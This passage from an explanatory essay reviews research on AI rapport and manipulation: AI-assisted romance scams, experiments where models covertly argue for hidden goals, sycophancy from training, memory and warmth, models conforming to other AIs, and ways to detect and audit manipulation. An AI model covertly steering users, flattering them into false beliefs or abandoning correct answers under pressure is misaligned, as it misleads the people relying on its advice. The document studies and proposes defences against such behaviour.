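Telling participants that their partner was an AI reduced closeness from an average of 4.17 to 3.72, whether a human or an AI had written the answers. Participants still felt closer to the supposed AI after the exchange than before it. Kleinert and colleagues also had participants play a game in which they could entrust money to their partner, but nearly half handed over the maximum, so the game couldn't be used to test whether closeness made people more trusting.

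The source of the trust affects whom a victim can usefully ask for advice. In an affinity fraud, the victim's friends may have invested too and can truthfully report that the promoter has always paid them. The friends of someone in a romance scam usually have no money at stake and have never spoken to the scammer, so their judgment is more independent. This gives scammers a reason to keep the relationship private. Insiders said they moved targets to encrypted apps and persuaded some to delete their dating apps, supposedly as a sign of commitment.

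Without anyone to vouch for the investment, the scammer has to overcome the victim's doubts alone. One victim told Gressel and colleagues that they had long refused to invest. The scammer praised this caution, apologized for causing any discomfort, and instead asked for help managing his own account. He then began talking about moving to the same city and building a life together.

Wincapita's members recruited one another, so its founder didn't have to win over more than 10,000 people himself. But a romance-baiting syndicate needs someone to spend weeks talking to every victim, so cheap automated conversation would be worth more to it than to a promoter like Madoff.

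### How hard it is to manipulate people

Skeptics argue that bots are unlikely to manipulate people reliably, because people aren't very good at it either. Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies found that flattery and similar tactics made people like the flatterer more, but being liked did not necessarily bring the flatterer any reward. In 2012 Feeley and colleagues reviewed experiments in which someone made a large request and, after being refused, made a smaller one. This made people more likely to agree but had no clear effect on whether they followed through. On this view, AI can send more messages than a human manipulator, but it depends on the same unreliable techniques.

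The largest recent experiment on the subject partly supports the skeptics. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India considered a question about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly argued for one side, while others read cards with similarly one-sided information.

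Talking to the model changed more people's beliefs about policy and investments than reading the cards did. The results for health were mixed. Participants could then spend some or all of a small bonus in line with their final opinion. The model increased the number who did so for investments, where the bonus was about a dollar, but did not significantly increase donations to a political cause or spending on a supplement.

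Instructing the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, made little consistent difference to how persuasive it was. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of its replies contained such a tactic with these instructions, compared with 8.8 percent with only the hidden goal. The two versions were about equally persuasive on policy, but the one instructed to manipulate had more effect on some beliefs about investments and health.

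But Akbulut and colleagues tested single conversations, some as short as five exchanges, which gives a model little chance to build a relationship. Velez and colleagues also found little effect in an eight-week experiment, but their assistant slipped political remarks into ordinary tasks and never tried to befriend participants.

Of these experiments, only Gressel and colleagues' trial tested a relationship built over several days. It is evidence that a bot can hold someone's trust for that long, but much weaker evidence that the trust would lead to a serious loss, since more than half of the participants refused even to install a free app. The skeptics may therefore be right that most people would resist if their savings were at stake.

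A scam can be profitable even if nearly everyone resists. Suppose a syndicate contacts 25,000 people, the number Anthropic counted, and 99.9 percent of them resist. If the other 25 lose $50,000 each, the syndicate takes $1.25 million. An experiment with 22 people, or even a few hundred, would probably not include anyone that vulnerable.

Losses from existing scams show that sustained manipulation works on some people. Americans reported losing nearly $1 billion to romance scams in 2025, 38 percent more than the year before, according to FBI figures in KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. People over 60 lost more than half of the total. The figures don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't, so they can't show that AI caused the increase.

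AI could also change whom scammers pursue. Syndicates now drop people with modest savings or persistent doubts because workers' time is limited. An AI agent could keep talking to these people for months at little extra cost. But Gressel and colleagues expect experienced staff to keep handling the final stage, because insiders described its tasks as too critical to automate. If AI took over the earlier stages, the number of experienced staff might limit how many people a syndicate could rob.

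## Assistants that come to mirror their users through memory and warmth

The scammers and the dating-app studio set out to deceive people, but an ordinary assistant can come to resemble its user without anyone at the company planning it. People tend to rate answers more highly when the answers match their own views, developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and memory gives the model information about what a particular user thinks. Researchers have tested the effects of ratings and memory more directly than the effect of training.

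### How training can reward agreement

Developers commonly refine a model by having people compare its answers, then training it to produce more answers like the ones they prefer. This goes wrong when people can't tell which answer is better. Suppose they notice a false statement only 40 percent of the time, and otherwise choose whichever answer agrees with them. In 60 percent of comparisons, they would then choose a false answer that agrees with them over a correct one that doesn't, and training would push the model toward such false answers.

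The models people use are agreeable. Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini without any special instructions in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. It chose the answer matching the user's stated view on 72 to 80 percent of questions in three standard tests, where 50 percent would be neutral. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the model ended with the right one 59.6 percent of the time. Instructions to put accuracy first raised this to 81.9 percent, so the model had been abandoning many correct answers it could have kept.

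These results fit the theory that training rewards agreement, but a model could also learn the habit from human writing, in which people often soften unwelcome facts. Naveed and Fain cite earlier evidence that people's ratings can favor agreement even when it is no more truthful. Myra Cheng and colleagues argue in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that training for user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic. They did not train any models in their experiments, so this is an inference.

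Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the assistant. Participants rated their trust in the ordinary version at an average of 4.26 out of 5, and in the accuracy-first version at 3.73. They trusted a version told to flatter users heavily about as much as the ordinary one, although in a separate test it finished with the right answer only 8.7 percent of the time under pressure. Participants never saw that test, so they did not knowingly prefer an inaccurate assistant, but their trust did not reflect its accuracy. They changed their opinions in 36 to 39 percent of discussions whichever version they used, so the extra trust did not make them change their minds more often.

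### Two weeks of conversation and a user profile

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how access to a real user's history affects a model's behavior. Researchers from MIT and Penn State University had 38 American college students use a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. The students asked it whatever they would normally ask an AI system, making an average of 90 requests each.

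The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal disputes. They adapted these from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and ended each with a question such as "Was I wrong?" Each model answered with no history, with a student's conversations, and with a "memory profile", a model's summary of the student based on those conversations. Another AI model counted an answer as sycophantic only if it did not suggest at all that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often this happened without history, then the change in percentage points.

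| Model | No history | With the student's conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

The memory profile more than doubled Gemini's rate of uncritical advice. But unlike the full conversations, the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the student.

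Other results also suggest that the models were not responding to the particular person. Unrelated conversations of the same length, written by ChatGPT and containing nothing about any user, raised the rate by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. In the two models the researchers checked, how well the model understood a student's personality made no significant difference. An assistant can therefore become more agreeable over time without becoming more like its user.

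To measure how much models mirror a user's viewpoint, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Students compared explanations written with and without their conversation history and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected their own political views. The history alone made no significant difference to the ratings. Many students had talked about coursework or cooking, which reveals little about their politics.

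Mirroring did increase when the model had worked out the student's political views. Each model described the student's politics, and the student rated the description from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model declined to guess. Each additional point was associated with a similarity rating 0.20 higher for Claude and 0.12 higher for GPT 4.1 Mini.

This is modest evidence of mirroring, because the students supplied both sets of ratings. A student who rates everything generously would call the description accurate and the explanation similar, and the researchers' equation did not adjust for that. The sample was also small. Jain and colleagues built their own memory profiles because they could not directly test the memory features of commercial assistants.

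Agreement and mirroring could affect trust differently. A user can notice an assistant saying "you did nothing wrong" and discount it, but would find it harder to notice that an explanation of tax policy leaves out objections the assistant would have included for someone with different politics.

### Training a model to sound warm

An assistant's tone can also affect what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), University of Oxford researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the results: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

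The warm models made more mistakes than their originals on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The increase in error rate ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.4.

The paper's abstract and the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, both give a much larger increase of 10 to 30 points. Those figures evidently come from the worst-affected models and conditions, since they are too large to be the average result on plain questions. The average gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy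 and agrees.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways, so the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama did worse on one. Warmth is therefore a better explanation for the mistakes than general damage. Instructing a model to be warm, instead of fine-tuning it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

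All five models date from 2024, and developers may have since found ways to make a model both kind and accurate. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

The study had no human users, so it can't show whether people trusted the warm models more. If they did, the models' influence would become less warranted, because people would rely more on models that were right less often. But warmth does not reliably increase trust, as Yazan and colleagues found in their flood-barrier experiment.

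### What approval does to users' judgment

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested how approval affects people who ask for advice about a dispute. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, all by writers whom its members had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in such a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those whose chatbot approved of their behavior rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends.

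Approval also affected what people wrote. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of people apologized or admitted fault after an approving reply, compared with 75 percent after a disapproving one. The letters are better evidence than ratings, although nobody had to send them.

Participants trusted the approving model 6 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The second figure measures intentions after a single session, so it doesn't show the dependence that the paper's title suggests.

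The experiments had no neutral chatbot. In the live conversations, the non-sycophantic version was told to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. Some of the difference between the groups may come from people doubting themselves after undeserved criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a better comparison, a neutral assistant that presents several perspectives without taking a side.

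The imagined disputes are more convincing on this point because Reddit users had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Approval therefore moved participants away from a judgment that came from neither the model nor the participants themselves, though that judgment reflects the opinions of one online forum.

### Shared membership or the pleasure of being right

Users might trust an assistant that agrees with them because it seems to belong to their group. A simpler explanation is that they like being told they are right, or take agreement as a sign of the assistant's good judgment. Trust based on group membership could plausibly extend from politics to investments, but someone who is merely pleased that an assistant took their side in a quarrel has less reason to follow its investment advice.

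Cheng and colleagues' results favor the simpler explanation. The disputes they studied concerned matters such as household chores and relatives, which don't mark anyone as a member of a group, yet approval still raised trust. Labeling the same reply as human or AI did not significantly change how much approval affected people's judgment of themselves, although people trusted replies labeled human more. A friendly, human-like tone didn't change that judgment either.

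Participants often described the approving model as "objective" or "fair", and approval had a larger effect on those who considered the adviser objective. They seem to have valued the approval as an impartial judgment rather than as support from an ally.

Basoah and colleagues found that speakers of African American English trusted an agent that used their dialect slightly less than one that used standard English. Together with Cheng and colleagues' results, this suggests that agreement can raise trust even without a shared group, but that using a group's dialect may not be enough on its own. The comparison is tentative, though, because the two experiments used different tasks and chatbots.

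Too much praise can lower people's trust in an assistant. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had participants rate replies to personal and workplace conflicts. Trust and perceived competence rose with moderate validation but fell when it became excessive, perhaps because the AI then seemed biased and eager to please. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which agreement lowered trust when a chatbot was also very friendly. These findings limit what flattery can achieve, but they don't show whether an assistant gains trust by flattering users or by seeming to belong to their group, since people can also doubt the sincerity of someone who claims to be one of them.

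In some settings, people still respond to the group an AI system seems to belong to. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people were warned that it favored the other party. Private conversation may make an assistant's agreement look more meaningful than it is. Burger and colleagues found with fingerprints that a shared trait impresses people less when they believe everyone has it. But users see only their own conversations, so they may not realize that the assistant agrees with their opponents too.

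Researchers could separate the explanations by having an assistant agree with some people about abortion and with others about how to arrange a kitchen, then giving everyone the same advice about a pension. If the first group followed the advice more often, people would be treating agreement partly as a sign of shared group membership.

### Agents that can buy things and send messages

Personal agents can take some actions that an assistant limited to conversation would have to persuade its user to take. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user leaves. Users can name their Dot, which appears as a colorful, fuzzy character. In December, OpenAI opened Dots to a cheaper subscription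 tier, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

*OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that Dots and Meta's rival agent, Muse, can read a user's emails, logins and calendar events. An inbox can reveal a person's religion, politics, friends and finances even if they never mention them to the assistant. In Jain and colleagues' study, a model mirrored a student's politics only when it could infer them. Two weeks of requests often didn't reveal enough for that, but years of email probably would.

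Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. This helps only if users look at what they are approving, and users who trust their Dot have a reason not to. Suppose ten of the purchases an agent proposes in a year are worse for the user than the alternatives. A user who properly examines one proposal in ten has about a 65 percent chance of examining at least one of the bad ones (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the user comes to trust the agent and examines only one in fifty, the chance falls to about 18 percent (1 − 0.98¹⁰), without the agent needing to change the user's mind about anything.

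Agents that send messages could also benefit from their users' reputations, as Wincapita benefited from its members'. If an agent wrote to a user's friends about a product, the friends might trust the message because they trust the user, who might not have read it closely. Researchers have not yet established how often users would let this happen, or whether users approve more proposals from an agent that mirrors them.

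### Steering for profit

Companies have a motive to make their assistants agreeable, since people say they would rather return to one that approves of them. The experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and with stock rankings showed that AI can influence financial choices, but in both, researchers set the model's goal and no company was trying to profit.

The dating-app studio that Anthropic investigated used invented companions to make money by deceiving customers about what they were paying for. This differs from the steering Bogen expects, in which a mainstream assistant quietly favors a sponsor. Dots and Muse have access to personal accounts, which would make such steering easier, but that access is not evidence that OpenAI or Meta is doing it.

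### Developers' rules on memory and honesty

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents five values, including honesty and transparency, human agency, and faithfulness to human intent. A new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under the revised spec, models should also strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

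Personalizing an answer can conflict with helping the user judge an issue. A model that remembers that a user prefers short answers should give short answers. If it remembers that the user opposes a carbon tax, it can use that to address the user's objections or to leave out evidence for the tax. Both answers would be personalized, but only the first would help the user judge the tax.

A written rule also has no effect until training changes the model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters, OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not fully reflect the revised Model Spec and says it is exploring new training methods. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many new examples have obvious answers and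 so give little guidance on hard cases.

Jain and colleagues propose that assistants show which stored details they used in an answer and let people reduce the amount of personalization. "There are many ways to personalize models without making them overly agreeable," Jain says in MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*. The results for GPT 5.1 partly support this, because a memory profile did not clearly increase its rate of uncritical advice. Even without a profile, though, 41 percent of its answers found no fault with the user in disputes where Reddit users had blamed the person who wrote the post.

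## How manipulative rapport could be detected

Jain and colleagues propose that assistants show which stored details they used. Users could then see that an answer was personalized, but not whose interests the personalization served. An assistant that knows a user's religion could use it to suggest a suitable charity or to sell them a bad investment. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to know whether the assistant's claims about itself are true, what it tells other people, and who profits from its advice.

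### Five warning signs

Unless the user has asked for role-play, an assistant that claims to belong to the user's church or to have grown up in the same town is making a false claim of membership, since software has no faith or hometown. Checking for false claims is less useful with human advisers, because a fraudster may be a real member of the group, as Madoff was.

It is also suspicious when an AI changes how it describes itself to match the user, but a few inconsistent answers, like Liv's, aren't enough to show that the changes follow the user's identity. Manipulators also appeal to similarity where it is irrelevant, as Taylor did when he used his faith to sell investments in sweepstakes machines.

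A hidden interest makes any of this more worrying, because a client can allow for an adviser's commission only if they know about it. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) treats concealment as a central feature of manipulation, in which the manipulator pursues an aim that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

The remaining sign is that an AI system discourages outside checks. Romance scammers move their targets to private apps, away from anyone who might warn them. An honest adviser has little to lose from a second opinion. The SEC's core advice to investors is to check independently.

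None of these signs proves manipulation. A friend may forget to mention a referral bonus, and a doctor may reasonably tell an anxious patient to stay off internet forums. Several signs together are much stronger evidence, for example when an assistant falsely claims to share the user's faith and then recommends a product whose seller is secretly paying for the recommendation.

### Why wording alone cannot decide

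Suppose an assistant tells a user, "I know how hard your family worked for these savings, so I'd look at this account first." The remark is merely friendly if the account is the best one available and the assistant recommends it to everybody. But if a bank pays for the recommendation and a better account exists, the assistant is using its knowledge of the family to make a poor choice feel considerate.

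A transcript would look identical in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a reviewer would need the terms of competing accounts, the company's contract with the bank and the answers that other users received. The content filters failed to detect romance-baiting conversations because they, too, checked only the messages.

### Manipulative tactics and changes of belief

Even when a model correctly identifies a manipulative tactic, the tactic may not have worked. Shen and colleagues tested this with PUPPET, a collection of 1,035 conversations between GPT-4o and people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

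After five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o, participants rated the statement again. For some, GPT-4o had a hidden aim that could harm them, such as making them more dependent on it or getting them to spend more. For others, it had a hidden aim meant to benefit them, and for the rest it had no hidden aim. In each of these three groups, it had personal information about only half of the participants, which made six conditions.

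Shen and colleagues used AI models to score the conversations, following four sets of instructions that earlier researchers had written for identifying lies, manipulation or persuasion in a text. They then compared the scores with how far each participant's rating had moved. All but one of the scores were almost uncorrelated with the size of the change. The exception, an overall rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation. Shen and colleagues conclude that models can learn to spot manipulative strategies, but that the strategies they find do not show how far people's beliefs moved.

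Models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change directly. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and the highest accounted for about 21 percent of the variation. Information about the participant's personality and background did not consistently improve the predictions. Some models also misjudged the average change, which was 3.3 points. GPT-4o predicted 2.0 and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1.

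This comparison somewhat favors direct prediction, because the models had each participant's first rating. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall much further, so the first rating alone helps predict the change. The typical participant's rating hardly moved, but the standard deviation was about 22 points. Some of that variation may have been chance, which would weaken the correlation for any detector.

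Accurate information also changes people's minds, so a change of belief doesn't prove manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues therefore separate process harm from outcome harm. An attempt to bypass someone's reasoning is a process harm, even if it fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. A detector can look for attempts in transcripts, but measuring outcomes requires evidence about the person.

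Akbulut and colleagues had an AI judge look for eight manipulative tactics in people's conversations with a model about policy. People were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their environment. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons, so some may be due to chance. If they are real, a simple count of manipulative tactics would combine tactics that increase the model's influence with others that reduce it. The eight tactics also don't include claiming to share the user's identity or mirroring their opinions.

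### A taxonomy that includes selective personalization

Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, define "hidden intentions" as covert patterns in a model's output that can steer what users believe or do, whether someone put them there or they arose by accident in training. Some of their ten categories, such as insecure code and excessive caution, have little to do with rapport.

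The category closest to rapport is selective personalization, in which a model mirrors the user's beliefs, tailors content to their personality or consistently flatters them, and so keeps them engaged. False claims of shared identity, such as "as a fellow developer", belong to a separate category about simulated agreement. Undisclosed product promotion and emotional manipulation also have their own categories. If an assistant claimed to share a user's faith, agreed with their politics and promoted a sponsor's account, its behavior would fall into at least three of the ten categories.

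To find out whether public models behave in these ways, the researchers wrote five prompts for each category and tried them on three models. Every model produced at least one example of the behavior. But the prompts were meant to draw it out, so the results show that it occurs, but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

The researchers then tested whether AI judges could recognize the behavior. They made two small models display it openly in half of the responses to 4,000 prompts. Each judge read the responses twice, once with a description of the particular behavior to look for and once with only general instructions to look for manipulation. The table shows the results for four of the judges. "False alarms" is the percentage of clean responses that the judge flagged, and "missed" is the percentage of manipulative responses that it did not flag.

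| Judge | False alarms, with description | Missed, with description | False alarms, general instructions | Missed, general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |

Without a description, Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the clean responses, while o3 missed half of the manipulative ones. Giving GPT-4.1 all ten descriptions at once reduced its misses to 9 percent but raised its false alarms to 29 percent. Current models may do better, although GPT-5.4 was not clearly better than the older GPT-4.1.

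One judge, QwQ-32B, produced visible reasoning, which often contained arguments that a manipulative response was harmless. The task was also easier than a real audit because each judge saw a single reply in which the manipulation was obvious. An assistant that gradually adopts a user's opinions over several months might never write a reply that looks suspicious by itself.

In *The Layer That AI Alignment Is Not Looking At*, Lerer proposes an "Affiliation Signal Score" that would combine five features of an assistant's replies, including how often it uses "we" and how closely it copies the user's vocabulary. The score is untested, and an honest assistant could easily score highly.

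### Why most alarms would be false

If manipulation is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its error rates are low. Suppose that 1 percent of conversations are manipulative, and that a detector flags 90 percent of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 percent of the others (its specificity). In 10,000 conversations, it would flag 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, would be correct.

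In general, the share of alarms that are right is

*sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)],

where *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of conversations that are manipulative. With the error rates in the table, GPT-4.1 would be right in about 8 percent of its alarms at the same prevalence, even with a description of what to look for. Nobody knows the true prevalence, which probably varies between companies and types of manipulation.

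A detector can be useful even if only 15 percent of the conversations it flags are manipulative. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations would find manipulation 15 times as often as reviewers who pick conversations at random. But a company that automatically blocked every flagged reply would mostly interrupt ordinary conversations.

Raising the detector's specificity helps more than raising its sensitivity. If it flagged 1 percent of ordinary conversations instead of 5 percent, the share of its alarms that are correct would rise from 15 percent to nearly half. If it still flagged 5 percent of ordinary conversations but caught every manipulative one instead of 90 percent of them, that share would rise only to 17 percent.

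Another option is to raise an alarm only when two detectors agree. If both had the original error rates and made their mistakes independently, they would jointly flag 81 manipulative conversations and about 25 ordinary ones, so about 77 percent of the alarms would be correct. However, two AI judges may make the same mistakes, and a judge that sees another's verdict may follow it.

### Models that follow other AI systems

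*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, September 2026) found that some models follow a wrong answer more readily when it comes from other AI systems. The researchers tested 12 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on questions with one correct answer. They then repeated the questions that each model had answered correctly by itself, this time showing it the same wrong answer from seven other participants.

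When the participants had no labels, models switched to the wrong answer 13.3 percent of the time. The rate rose to 17.4 percent when the prompt described the participants as AI assistants like the model itself. When it described them as human, the rate was 11.8 percent, which was not clearly different from the rate without labels.

Meaningless labels also had an effect. Models assigned to "Group Blue" followed a wrong Blue majority 16.4 percent of the time, but a wrong Green majority only 4.2 percent of the time. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models learn this pattern from human writing, in which people often trust insiders and doubt outsiders. The models have no reputation to protect and nothing to gain from a group, so the result is not evidence of loyalty between machines.

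A single correct dissenter sharply reduced conformity in Asch's experiments on people, but did not reliably do so in models. When one human answered correctly against a wrong AI majority, models sided with the majority more often than when no human took part.

Some forms of automated review have models use other systems' opinions, so a tendency to favor AI opinions over human ones could matter for detecting manipulation. If several AI judges have passed a conversation and one human reviewer objects, another AI judge might give the objection too little weight. Soffer and colleagues also suggest that a judge comparing answers labeled as human and AI might favor the AI ones. They did not test either situation, and a judge that reads a long transcript has more evidence than a model answering multiple-choice questions.

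Asking the models to reason before answering halved how often they followed an unlabeled majority, to 6.7 percent, and removed most of the effect of the labels. Soffer and colleagues also recommend that each system commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. For AI judges, this would mean recording each verdict separately and hiding whether the other reviewers are human.

### Comparing what an assistant tells different users

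An auditor can check whether the assistant gives other people the same advice, without having to interpret a friendly sentence. Srivastav and colleagues warn that hidden steering may appear only with certain users. They cite research in which a model usually responded appropriately but subtly steered users who seemed vulnerable. An auditor who samples conversations at random could easily miss this.

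In a paired test, testers pose as users who differ only in the identity they state, and ask an assistant the same question. One might write, "I'm a Baptist and I'd like to open a savings account," while another writes only, "I'd like to open a savings account." Testers start each conversation from a new account so that the assistant has no other information about the user. They repeat each conversation many times because a model's answers vary.

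Testers can compare the assistant's self-description, the facts it gives and its recommendations across users. If it claims to be Baptist only when the user is, it is changing its identity to match. If it tells one user about a withdrawal fee but not another, the two will make their decisions based on different information. A difference in tone alone would be much less serious.

Suppose testers hold 400 neutral chats, in which the user mentions no religion, and 400 matched chats, in which the user mentions one and the assistant presents itself as a fellow believer. The assistant recommends a sponsor's account in 120 of the neutral chats (30 percent) and 168 of the matched ones (42 percent). The difference is 12 percentage points, and its 95 percent interval is approximately

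0.12 ± 1.96 × √[(0.30 × 0.70)/400 + (0.42 × 0.58)/400],

or about 5 to 19 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole difference.

The calculation treats all 800 chats as independent. If the testers used 400 different questions and asked each one in both a matched and a neutral chat, they could compare the two answers to each question and usually get a more precise result. Suppose the assistant recommended the sponsor in both chats for 100 questions, only in the matched chat for 68 and only in the neutral chat for 20. The difference is still 12 points, but the interval narrows to about 8 to 16.

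Recommendations can differ for innocent reasons. An observant Muslim may want an account that pays no interest, so an assistant that recommends one is responding to a real need. Testers should therefore choose products for which the stated identity is irrelevant. They could also include chats in which the user mentions an unrelated detail, such as a hobby, to see whether any personal remark has the same effect. It would be more suspicious if recommendations rose only for the sponsor than if they also rose for equally good rivals.

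An assistant could also pass the paired comparison while misleading users of all backgrounds equally often. If it recommended the sponsor's poor account to 42 percent of users in each group, the comparison would show no difference. Testers would also have to compare its recommendations with an independent ranking of the accounts.

Detecting small effects requires many more conversations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 31 percent, testers would need more than 33,000 chats of each kind. Software can run that many, but a company might recognize the test accounts and treat them differently. The test also can't show whether anyone at the company intended the difference, or whether real users would follow the advice.

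### Testing whether similarity makes people follow bad advice

To find out whether users would follow an assistant's advice, researchers need a trial with people in which the assistant creates a sense of similarity with the user on one topic and gives advice on another.

Researchers could have participants discuss a political issue with an assistant randomly assigned to agree with them, disagree with them or take no position. The same assistant would then help them choose between two fictional savings accounts that are identical except for their fees. It would recommend the cheaper account to half of each group and the more expensive one to the other half. Participants would receive a bonus that depended on their choice, and the researchers would count how often they followed the bad advice.

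Suppose 30 percent of people follow bad advice from an assistant with no stated position, and 40 percent follow the same advice from one that agrees with them. The advice is equally bad, so agreement has given the assistant unwarranted influence. If the experiment used only good advice, the same extra reliance would look like a benefit. Comparing the agreeing and disagreeing assistants with the neutral one would also show whether agreement adds trust or disagreement reduces it.

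The trial would need about 350 people in each group, or 2,100 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 30 and 40 percent. The researchers could also let participants open a table of fees before deciding. If fewer people opened it after talking with an agreeable assistant, that would suggest rapport discourages checking even when the assistant never argues against it. Another version could include a warning, since telling people that ChatGPT favored the opposing party reduced its influence.

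Akbulut and colleagues have tried putting money at stake without exposing people to a serious loss. They offered participants the chance to invest a small bonus in fictional funds, and said a replay of past market data could double the money, leave it unchanged or halve it. No investment took place, and the researchers explained this afterwards. They argue that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, so a trial like this can't show what people would do with their life savings.

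One trial would not be enough to describe users everywhere. Akbulut and colleagues compared participants in India with those in Britain and the United States and found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons. Ideally, researchers would also repeat the trial with people who had used the assistant for several weeks.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation, but a regulator must prove more than friendliness, flattery or even a false identity. The German regulator's guide, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, lists four conditions that must all hold for the main ban to apply. A company or person must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior, and must cause significant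 harm or be reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban can apply without any intention to manipulate. This matters for assistants that learn in training to flatter or mirror their users, possibly without anyone having planned it. But a regulator would still have to show that the assistant used a prohibited technique, and a tendency to agree may not count as one.

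In the hypothetical example of the sponsored account, the paired test could help show that the assistant used the technique, particularly if it had lied about its religion and concealed the sponsor. To prove material distortion, the regulator would need evidence that the technique impaired users' ability to make an informed decision and so led them to make one they would not otherwise have made. A trial with people could supply some of that evidence, but the regulator would also want records of what the assistant's actual customers did.

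Significant harm may be the hardest part to prove. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a law firm's summary of non-binding European Commission guidance, lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Relevant factors include how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the effects accumulate. An account that costs each customer 20 euros a year might not qualify, while one that took their retirement savings probably would. The guidance gives personalized recommendations based on transparent algorithms and the user's preferences as an example of lawful persuasion, but a recommendation based on a concealed payment would not fit that description.

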